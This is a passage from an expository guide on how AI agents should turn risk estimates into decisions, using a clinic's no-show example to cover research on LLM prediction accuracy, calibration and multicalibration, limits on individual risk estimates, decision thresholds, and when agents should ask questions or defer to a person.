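Kuo, Chen and colleagues came close to Meehl's conditions in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant and a statistical model the same 18 facts about 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 died. The statistical model, trained on 1,016 other patients, scored 0.913. GPT-5.3 Instant scored between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on the prompt.

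Results on other hospital data are similar. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), untrained language models did far worse than every trained model at predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions, and asking them to reason step by step made their ranking worse. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) also compared four clinicians with a trained model at predicting deaths. One did better than the model, one did about as well and two did worse. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did worse than the trained model.

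In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) found that a model can be good at estimating typical survival but worse at predicting which patients will live longer. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with five kinds of cancer would live, and compared its answers with those of statistical models trained on similar patients. For prostate cancer in one of the two datasets, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 5.5 years, against 6.6 for the trained model. But it put pairs of these patients in the right order by survival only about 75% of the time, against about 82% for the trained model. The trained models ranked patients better for every cancer in both datasets.

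A language model is more useful when there are few past patients to learn from. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, then asked them about new patients. The tasks covered deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and types of leukemia. With 10 examples, the language models ranked patients about as well as conventional methods did with 50. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed everything that showed the task was medical, including the task description, the test names and the meaning of the outcomes, so it evidently came from medical knowledge the models already had. Bigan and Dufour are affiliated with a firm called TinyPred and may have a commercial interest in the result, but it makes sense, because an actuarial rule needs past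 outcomes to learn from and general knowledge helps most when there are few of them.

### Showing a model similar patients

An agent might try to combine the two approaches by looking up a few similar patients before making a prediction. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, using hospital records covering 11 types of cancer. The model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's risk of death within 90 days of leaving the hospital. It read the patient's discharge summary either alone, after the summaries and outcomes of five similar patients, or after those of five patients chosen at random.

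| What the model read | AUC | Accuracy | Share predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary only | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| With five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| With five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

The examples made the model more accurate but worse at ranking patients. Both can happen because the model had predicted far too many deaths. Only 16% of the patients died, so any prompt that made it predict death less often would tend to raise its accuracy. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time, more often than any row of the table. When Zhan and colleagues instead used only the summary and chose a better cutoff for each cancer, accuracy rose to 86.5%.

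With the original search method, the similar patients were no more useful as examples than the random ones. With a better search tool, they were slightly more useful and recovered about half of the loss in ranking, but the model still did best with no examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients better without examples, and similar patients were no more useful to it than random ones.

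The model's answers also rose with the number of deaths among the five examples. Kuo and colleagues found a similar pattern using only examples of patients who had died. With those examples, GPT-5.3 Instant put the risk of death at 50% or more for about 69% of patients, up from about 54% without examples. Only 20% of the patients died. Five patients are such a small reference class that the outcome rate among them is mostly luck. A clinic's agent could make the same mistake if it looked up five patients like Dana and found three missed appointments.

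Qwen3-8B, given only the summary, ranked patients about as accurately as conventional text classifiers trained on hundreds of labeled cases. So a language model can match a trained rule when the evidence is mostly prose, but a rule trained on many outcomes tends to be more accurate when the evidence is already in a table. More capable models than these are now available and may have narrowed the gap. A clinic with records of thousands of past appointments still has little reason to rely on an agent's guess, because it can calculate the risk from those records.

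### When an agent builds the rule

An agent could also write the program that fits a statistical rule to the clinic's records, but it would have to decide exactly what the rule should predict. In the clinic's earlier figures on reminder calls, patients who had missed an appointment before missed 40% of their appointments with a call and 50% without one. A rule fitted to all 400 of these patients would put their risk at 42.5%. That is too low for deciding who needs a call, because it includes patients who got one. The clinic should instead use the risk without a call, which is 50% if the called and uncalled patients are otherwise alike.

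Zhang and Coston asked language models to write such programs for child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, and the program was supposed to estimate what would happen without intervention. One suitable method was to fit the rule only to people who had received no intervention. This works if they are comparable to people with the same recorded facts who did receive one.

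When the request didn't mention the problem, none of the six models in the first round dealt with it in the child-welfare or health-care programs. Five newer models dealt with it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the program didn't fix it. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the programs were correct. For the newer models, a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes was almost always enough, so they evidently could solve the problem but often didn't do so unprompted.

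### Whether models notice exceptions

If a rule supplies the usual prediction, an agent may contribute most by noticing when the rule doesn't apply. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ability. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when another fits better.

The test contains 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical, but the second changes one or a few important facts, which changes the correct diagnosis. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, sharp chest pain and trouble breathing, and a relative once had a collapsed lung. In the first case, the man has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lungs, and the family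 history remains as a distraction.

The main measure is the trap rate, the share of pairs in which a model repeats its diagnosis of the first case for the second, where it is wrong. Only pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly are counted. The table covers the ten general-purpose models. Its last column, calculated from the published results, shows the share of the counted pairs in which the model switched to the correct diagnosis. In the remaining pairs, it switched to another wrong answer.

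| Model | First case correct | Trap rate | Second case also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 41.1% | 44.9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 47.1% | 26% |
| GLM-4.6 | 39.7% | 47.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
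| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |

Five models built for medicine had trap rates from 36.7% to 66.1%. The lowest rate came from a small model that diagnosed only 15% of the first cases correctly, so its low rate isn't evidence of skill. Two systems that combine several copies of a model had trap rates of 40% and 42%, but they were less accurate on the first cases than the model was alone.

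Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to stick with their first diagnosis, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit the pattern, but among the three Qwen3 models the smallest had the highest trap rate. GPT-5 found the new diagnosis as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its trap rate was higher because, when it was wrong, it more often repeated the old diagnosis instead of choosing a third one.

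The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the errors of three models into types, and human experts checked part of the sorting. In "blindness", the model's reasoning never mentioned the decisive fact. In "underthinking", the reasoning mentioned the fact but didn't follow up what it implied. In "overthinking", the model invented an explanation that made the fact fit the old diagnosis. These types made up about 35%, 43% and 22% of GPT-5's own errors, so in most of them its reasoning mentioned the decisive fact but the diagnosis was still wrong.

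Chen and colleagues also built a system that lists the patient's facts separately from its first guesses, then searches for evidence that would distinguish the possible diseases. With Qwen3-32B, these steps raised accuracy on the first cases from 40% to 55% and lowered the trap rate from 43% to 38%. When the system could also store lessons from 853 solved training cases, accuracy rose to 69% and the trap rate fell to 34%, but it still diagnosed both cases correctly in only 24% of all pairs.

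These numbers call for some caution. Three of the models tested, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also decided which pairs were good enough to include. Each pair needed two of their three votes, so they must often have accepted a diagnosis that one of them later missed. They may be better at checking a proposed diagnosis than at thinking of it. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, which is some reassurance. However, no doctors took the test for comparison. The newest models tested date from 2025.

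These cases also differ somewhat from broken-leg cases, in which a fact overrides a strong and reliable expectation. The researchers chose patients for whom the two diagnoses had nearly equal probabilities in the source data, so the changed fact only has to decide between them. The test therefore measures attention to decisive details more than the ability to overrule a good base rate.

It also counts only the exceptions that a model misses. A model that abandoned the usual diagnosis whenever a case included an odd detail could have a trap rate of zero. To meet Meehl's demand, the test would also need pairs in which the changed detail makes no difference, so that researchers could count how often a model wrongly treats a case as an exception.

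## What calibration means for one person

A clinic can't tell from one appointment whether 18% was the right estimate of Dana's risk of missing it. It can only check such estimates over many patients. An agent is calibrated if 30% of the patients it rates at a 30% risk miss their appointments, and the same holds for every other probability it uses.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose 300 of a clinic's 1,000 patients miss their appointments. An agent that gives every patient a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish between patients. Another agent gives half of the patients a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. In the low-risk half, 50 patients miss their appointments, and in the high-risk half, 250 do. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts have better resolution, meaning they separate groups with different outcome rates.

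The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, depends on both properties. It has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

= Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>(*q*<sub>k</sub> − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of patients who get the forecast *p*<sub>k</sub>, *q*<sub>k</sub> is the rate of missed appointments among them, and *q* is the overall rate. The uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, so no forecaster can reduce it. In the clinic, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

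The table also includes an agent that separates the same two halves but forecasts risks of 5% and 35% for them, which are too low. The last column is the average loss per patient if the clinic double-books everyone whose forecast is above its 40% threshold.

| Forecasts for the two halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
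| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 5% and 35% | 0.0125 | 0.04 | 0.1825 | 0.90 |

If the agent forecasts 30% for everyone, the clinic never double-books and loses 900 units on 300 empty slots. If it forecasts 10% for the low-risk half and 50% for the high-risk half, the clinic double-books the high-risk half and loses 650 units: 150 on 50 empty slots and 500 on the 250 high-risk patients who come. Forecasts of 5% and 35% rank patients as well as forecasts of 10% and 50%, and have a better Brier score than 30% for everyone. But both are below the threshold for double-booking, so the clinic still loses 900 units.

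An agent can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It appeared calibrated for costs among both Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups.

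### Calibration within many groups

A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated within the community, but the lender would turn away members who were very likely to repay. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires forecasts to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection can be very large, such as all the groups defined by combining four recorded facts.

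Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Start with any set of predictions.
2. Within each group, take the members who have the same prediction and compare it with their actual outcome rate.
3. If the two differ by more than α, change those members' predictions to the actual rate.
4. Repeat until no gap larger than α remains.

Each correction lowers the Brier score, so the algorithm must eventually stop, as the reconciliation of two models does.

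The 1,000 patients in the reconciliation example miss 24% of their appointments overall. The clinic starts by predicting 24% for everyone and chooses a tolerance of 4 points. Its collection contains four groups: patients under 30, older patients, early bookers and later bookers. Early bookers miss 45% of their appointments and later bookers miss 19%, so the clinic changes their predictions to those rates. It then finds that, among the patients now predicted at 45%, the 80 under 30 miss 37.5% and the 120 older ones miss 50%. It corrects both predictions and makes similar corrections among the later bookers. The Brier score falls from 0.182 to 0.166. Dana's prediction is now 37.5%, even though the collection has no separate group for patients under 30 who book early.

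The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. But under the researchers' bound, halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as many records, and halving the size of the smallest group requires nearly three times as many. Searching a very large collection of groups can take a long time, and the researchers show that there is probably no faster method that works in general. They also prove that making an existing model multicalibrated increases its squared error only slightly, if at all, and that large corrections reduce it.

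The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is all the patients who will miss their next appointment, and forecasts calibrated within it would have to give each of them a 100% risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while equally sunny days in the other city were given 20%. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand. Multicalibration therefore protects only groups that someone can identify from the recorded facts. If a lender records only each applicant's community, multicalibration can't protect the reliable applicants within it.

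### What no method can guarantee

Patients want a forecast that is reliable for them, not just for a group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 points. Split conformal prediction can produce such ranges. It fits a model to half of the past patients, measures the model's errors on the other half, and sets the margin so that about 95% of those errors fall within it. If new patients come from the same population as past ones, at least 95% of the ranges will be right on average, whatever that population looks like. However, if 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else.

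Without assumptions about the population, no method can guarantee 95% for each individual in any useful way. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work about methods that must achieve 95% for almost every combination of patient characteristics, in every possible population. Such a method gives ranges of infinite expected length for almost all patients, except those whose exact combination of characteristics has a probability above zero. If the characteristics include a continuous measurement, such as exact weight, no patient meets that exception. No past patient then matches the new one exactly, and without assumptions, there is no basis for predicting this patient's result from those of similar patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent result, in which the method's range must include any given conceivable outcome at least 95% of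 the time.

Weakening the requirement helps little. Suppose the ranges must be right 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, but not in smaller ones. Barber and colleagues prove that such ranges can be essentially no narrower than ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Useful guarantees become possible if the method has to work only for a limited collection of subgroups, such as patients who are close on some measure of similarity, or if one has enough data and assumes that risk changes smoothly from one patient to the next.

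For a missed appointment, the clinic wants a range for the probability itself. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked for a weaker guarantee, that the range contains the true probability for 90% of patients on average. If no exact combination of characteristics has a probability above zero, and the guarantee must hold for every population, the range still can't be narrow. When every patient's true risk is 30%, its average length is at least:

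1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.83

So it covers at least 83 of the 100 percentage points, no matter how many patients the clinic has records of.

This happens because the clinic's data would look the same if 30% of patients were certain to miss their appointments and the rest were certain to come. If each patient appears only once, the clinic can't rule this out, so a valid range must often extend to 0 or 100%. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), by Imrey and Dawid, likewise points out that offenders' outcomes can't fully determine their individual risks.

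The clinic can still make useful estimates despite the theorem. If it records only age band and booking date, many patients share the same facts, and the clinic can estimate the rate for that group quite precisely. Repeated appointments also help, since Dana's record rules out that Dana always comes or never does. But to predict from that record, the clinic must assume that Dana's habits are fairly stable, and the theorem excludes such assumptions.

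### Dawid on individual risk

Barber's theorem treats each patient's probability as a fact that data may fail to reveal. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) questions whether such a fact exists. Suppose we want the risk that a student, Karl, will fail a statistics exam. We could use the share of his exams that Karl fails or the share of students who fail this exam, and the two will usually differ. This is the reference class problem again, and Dawid doubts that adding more facts about Karl would lead to one true figure.

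Dawid therefore also starts from the other direction, with a forecaster's probabilities for individual events, however the forecaster arrived at them, and asks which outcomes would discredit them. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall. But it rains on either all or none of the odd-numbered days, so checking only those days exposes the forecaster's ignorance. The strictest test checks every set of days that someone could select in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

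If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test over an endless series of events, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero. Checks on groups therefore almost determine the probabilities of individual events. But a forecaster could change the forecast for Dana, or for any finite number of patients, and still pass, so this result does not determine any one person's risk. It also provides no way to find the right forecasts, and no method is guaranteed to pass the test whatever happens.

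A forecast also depends on the information used. Dana's risk is 30% given only age and 37.5% given age and booking date. These figures are consistent because the forecasts that use both age and booking date average 30% across all patients under 30. A probability between 0 and 100% can be right even if everything is predetermined, as long as the forecaster doesn't know the causes.

Dawid concludes that we shouldn't judge forecasts by how close they are to people's objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". We can instead place limited trust in a forecaster whose earlier forecasts passed suitable tests. More detail can make forecasts more informative, but it also makes them harder to calibrate, so Dawid thinks a few simple facts may sometimes work better. Testing calibration is more practical for a clinic than searching for Dana's true risk. The clinic can check whether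 an agent's 18% forecasts come true 18% of the time, including among patients with short records or early bookings.

### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Many writers on algorithmic fairness defend calibration within groups such as races on the grounds that a score then "means the same thing" for people in each group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everybody belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80% risk. The table shows the actual rates among people who get this score, with equal numbers in each cell:

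| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% in every row, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three.

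We can therefore use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right reference class for her. Hu argues that defenders of calibration assume this without giving a reason. Race is also very unlikely to be the right class for everyone, because then no further fact, such as a disability, could change anyone's risk. And if we had a method for finding each person's correct class, we could look up the rate in that class and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score. Multicalibration covers more groups, but any imperfect predictor will still be miscalibrated in some of them.

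Hu considers two ways to weaken the claim. One is to say that calibration concerns only the average member of a group, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to a person with a misleading score. The other is to say that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu replies that an algorithm usually combines many facts about Emily and doesn't treat her specifically as a woman or as a white person. A statistic alone can't show that she received a wrong score because she is a woman or because she is white.

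Dawid's analysis suggests a better reply. If a probability always depends on some body of information, calibration by race means that someone who knows only the score has no reason to change the estimate on learning the person's race. This property is useful, and it doesn't require identifying Emily's one correct reference class. Someone who also learns Emily's sex should lower the estimate, just as they should revise it for any other relevant evidence.

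The reply defends a more modest claim than the one Hu attacks. If an official acts whenever the risk exceeds 75%, the score leads to action against Emily, while the more detailed records would not. An agent that can see all three facts cannot justify relying on calibration by race. Hu is therefore right that calibration within a few groups doesn't ensure fair treatment of each person. But calibration is still useful as a test, and Hu doesn't rule out that use. The score passed the tests by race and age, but its failure by sex shows that it misleads people about some women and some men.

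### How well calibrated language models are

A language model can state a probability in its answer, such as "30%", and researchers can also read the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words, called token probabilities. The stated probability and the token probabilities can differ widely for the same question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users and other software agents usually see only the text, so they depend on the stated probabilities.

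*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared token probabilities with stated probabilities using folktexts, a software package that turns US census records into questions. In the main task, 17 models received ten facts, such as age and occupation, about each of 160,000 people and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For token probabilities, the researchers offered the answers A and B in both orders and averaged the results. For stated probabilities, they asked the models for a number between 0 and 1.

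The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, and the AUC for some of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual rate across ten bins of people, grouped by predicted probability and weighted by the number of people in each bin. AUC measures how well the predictions rank people. A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions.

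| Model | Error, token | Error, stated | AUC, token | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat-tuned) | 18 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini (chat-tuned) | 24 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 17 | 13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat-tuned | 21 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 20 | 27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat-tuned | 27 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

A conventional machine-learning model trained on 1.5 million census records had a calibration error of about zero and an AUC of 0.90. The language models ranked people nearly as well, but their probabilities were much less accurate.

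Chat tuning generally made token probabilities less well calibrated. Base models tended to give probabilities near 50% even when the facts justified more confidence, whereas chat-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, but went from 7 points underconfident to 22 points overconfident. Asking chat-tuned models to state a probability as a number usually reduced the calibration error but made ranking slightly worse, and it didn't reliably help base models. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five census tasks, but it wasn't always the same model, so good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

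The errors could also differ by group. In an earlier version of the paper, the chat-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The gap for Yi 34B was 13 points. These were the worst cases, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transportation. The median calibration error, using token probabilities, was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions were often too high or too low throughout, rather than too extreme as in the census test. The models could identify which facts mattered but misestimate how common the outcome was. A model's own estimate of how well it would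 do on a task was a comparatively poor guide to its performance. But its more extreme predictions tended to be more accurate, so an operator could send cases with less extreme predictions to a person.

Studies from 2026 don't settle whether a model's token probabilities or its stated probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the better kind can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. *TRIAGE* (2026) cites a comparison of six open models on five medical datasets in which token probabilities ranked patients better than stated ones, especially for small models and uneven outcomes. *TRIAGE* also explains that it is difficult to train a model to state good probabilities because medical records show whether a patient died, but not what the patient's risk was. Using the outcomes as targets would teach the model to state only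 0 or 100%.

Newer models can be very well calibrated when they have relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. But these were not predictions about people, and in the experiment by Kuo and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Instant greatly overestimated intensive-care patients' risk of death. There seems to be no test like folktexts for the leading models of late 2026, so a clinic would have to check its agent's forecasts against its own records.

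If the forecasts are miscalibrated, the clinic can often correct them by fitting a simple curve that converts each stated probability into the rate observed in past cases. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for models that labeled texts about US monetary policy. The best correction cut GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 22 points to 3. Its Brier score improved only from 0.276 to 0.229, while using the same well-chosen probability for every label would have scored 0.25 at worst. The corrected probabilities were calibrated but still did little to separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

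## From a probability to an action

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle whether the clinic should double-book, because that also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. An agent can also ask the patient, hand the decision to a person, or choose an action it can undo. It makes the same kind of decision many times, and its early choices affect what it can learn later.

### The decision threshold

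Let *p* be the chance that a patient misses the appointment. An unneeded second booking costs the clinic 2 units, so double-booking has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*). An empty slot costs 3, so leaving the slot alone has an expected loss of 3*p*. Double-booking is better when:

3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

This is the decision threshold that earlier sections used. In general, it equals the harm from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from failing to act when action is needed. Doubling both harms doesn't change the threshold.

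The same probability can call for different actions when the stakes differ. Dana's 18% risk is well below the 40% threshold for an ordinary slot, so the agent does not double-book it. But if Dana has booked a scanner, and an idle scanner counts as a loss of 12 units, the threshold falls to 2/14, or 14%, and the agent should double-book. For a patient with a 45% risk, the agent should normally double-book. If that patient is frail and a long wait in a crowded room would count as a loss of 6 units, the threshold rises to 6/9, or 67%, and the agent should not double-book.

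An agent may reason that most patients who book early come, so this one will too, without calculating a threshold. This amounts to using a threshold of 50%, which is correct only if both mistakes cause the same loss, and nobody at the clinic decided that they do. For a patient with a 45% risk of missing the appointment, the expected loss is 1.35 units if the agent leaves the slot alone and 1.10 if it double-books. Over 1,000 such patients, the agent's reasoning adds an expected loss of 250 units.

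The damage is greater when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 2% of patients, and the reaction is 100 times as bad as going without the drug. A doctor should withhold the drug whenever the risk exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that prescribes it because most people tolerate it would be right about 98% of patients and still do more harm than good.

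### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent knows only that a patient booked early, so the risk of a missed appointment is 45%. It can send a message asking whether the patient will come. Of the patients who will come, 90% say yes. Of those who won't, 20% also say yes. The rest of both groups say no or don't reply.

| Reply | Share of patients | Risk after the reply | Better choice | Loss it adds |
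|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will come" | 58.5% | 15% | Leave the slot alone | 0.27 |
| Anything else | 41.5% | 87% | Double-book | 0.11 |

The last column multiplies the share of patients for whom the choice is wrong by the loss from each mistake. For example, 9% of all patients say that they will come and then don't (0.45 × 0.20), and the loss for each of them is 3 units. The message lowers the expected loss from 1.10 to 0.38 units, so the agent should send it if doing so adds less than 0.72 units of loss, counting the patient's time and annoyance.

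A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the decision. For a patient with a 5% risk, a "no" or silence raises the risk only to 30%, so the agent would still leave the slot unchanged. For Dana, the message is worth about 0.27 units if patients with similar records reply in the same way. This is less than 0.72 because Dana's attendance record has already removed much of the uncertainty. If opening the record takes no extra effort, the agent should do so before it messages anyone.

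Several systems now use this calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant ask only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting at once. A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have to tune that level for each task, and that other existing methods ignore the stakes. Their own method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

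### Whether models look for missing facts

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated the risk of conversations with real users in four countries twice, first on their own and then using what the same user had revealed earlier. Of the conversations first rated low-risk, 25% to 26% were rated high-risk the second time. Only 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk were later rated low-risk.

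Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested whether models notice that they lack such facts. They wrote 30 requests for advice, invented 10 people, and listed the facts that a good answer to each request would use or ask about. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, these include heart problems. Five models answered, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

When the models had no information about the person, they mentioned about two missing facts per answer. When the researchers added a short summary of the person, every model mentioned fewer. Some decline is reasonable, since the summary supplies some of those facts. But the share of answers containing invented information also rose, from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. Harmful advice, however, became less common in all five models.

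Litvak and Liu then gave the models a checklist of things they might not know, such as the person's health, deadlines, dependents and past attempts. Each item was either filled in or marked "unknown". When the models had no personal facts, the checklist roughly doubled the number of missing facts they mentioned. Harmful advice fell from 5–19% of answers to 1–10%. The models are mostly old and the people are fictional, but the checklist takes very little effort to try.

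An agent must also work out which missing facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated colleague knew facts that were missing from the records, for instance that one vehicle had to be back by ten o'clock. To work out what each fact was worth, the researchers found the plan that did least badly whether or not the fact was true, then measured how much that plan could still lose. In a task about blending candy, the true price of maltose changed the best recipe, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowered the profit, so there was no reason to ask about it.

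When the models had to ask for the facts, their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. Many important facts had a decoy, a similar-sounding fact that made no difference to the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys. On the larger tasks, they were no more likely to uncover an important fact than a decoy. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly eleven questions per task on these larger tasks but learned only 37% of the important facts.

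*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a similar gap in programming and database tasks. Agents solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts with complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask a person. Rewarding a smaller model for well-chosen questions improved its judgment, so developers can train this skill.

Simply making an agent ask more questions is less effective. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had nine agents carry out 74 web tasks for simulated users who differed in age, education, income and other respects. The agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but 44% when the users made the same requests in their own words. In information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases (23% and 12%). Across all tasks, 24% of the agents' 609 questions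 concerned something the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its results did not improve.

In another test, GPT-6 Astra could see the user's profile. Its answers became shorter for older users, and its score on their information tasks fell by 7 points. The profile apparently led it to adjust its answers to the kind of person asking, without helping it meet that person's requirements. In 60% of the cases that lost points, though, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong, so missing information was not the main problem in this study.

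In four studies at Google with 163 participants, people with health questions valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Better Health Conversations*). So agents needn't avoid questions for fear of annoying people.

### Handing the decision to a person

The agent can also pass a case to the receptionist. Suppose this costs 0.5 units on average, including the receptionist's time and any mistakes the receptionist makes. The agent should do so when both of its own options have a higher expected loss:

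3*p* > 0.5 and 2(1 − *p*) > 0.5, or *p* between 17% and 75%

The agent can safely leave the slot alone below this range and double-book above it. It should pass cases near the threshold to the receptionist, because its expected loss is highest there. If the receptionist is busy and the loss from passing on a case rises to 1 unit, the range shrinks to between 33% and 50%.

A person's time is often the scarcest resource. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that work for one person, where one agent's question delays the answer to another's. It also finds that agents with more independent work may ask sooner because they lose less time waiting, which increases the demands on the person. When deciding whether to refer a case, a clinic should therefore consider how much the referral would delay other cases.

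The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a weaker model that can hand a task to a stronger one, and shows that the method works only as well as the weaker model estimates its own chance of success. If an agent estimates a patient's risk at 10% when it is really 40%, it will keep a case that it needs to pass on.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes two timing mistakes that coding agents make. An agent may keep trying after it has enough evidence that it can't get past an obstacle, or give up before it has that evidence. A clinic's agent would make the first mistake if it kept messaging a disconnected number, and the second if it referred Dana's case without opening the attendance record.

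### Choosing an act that can be undone

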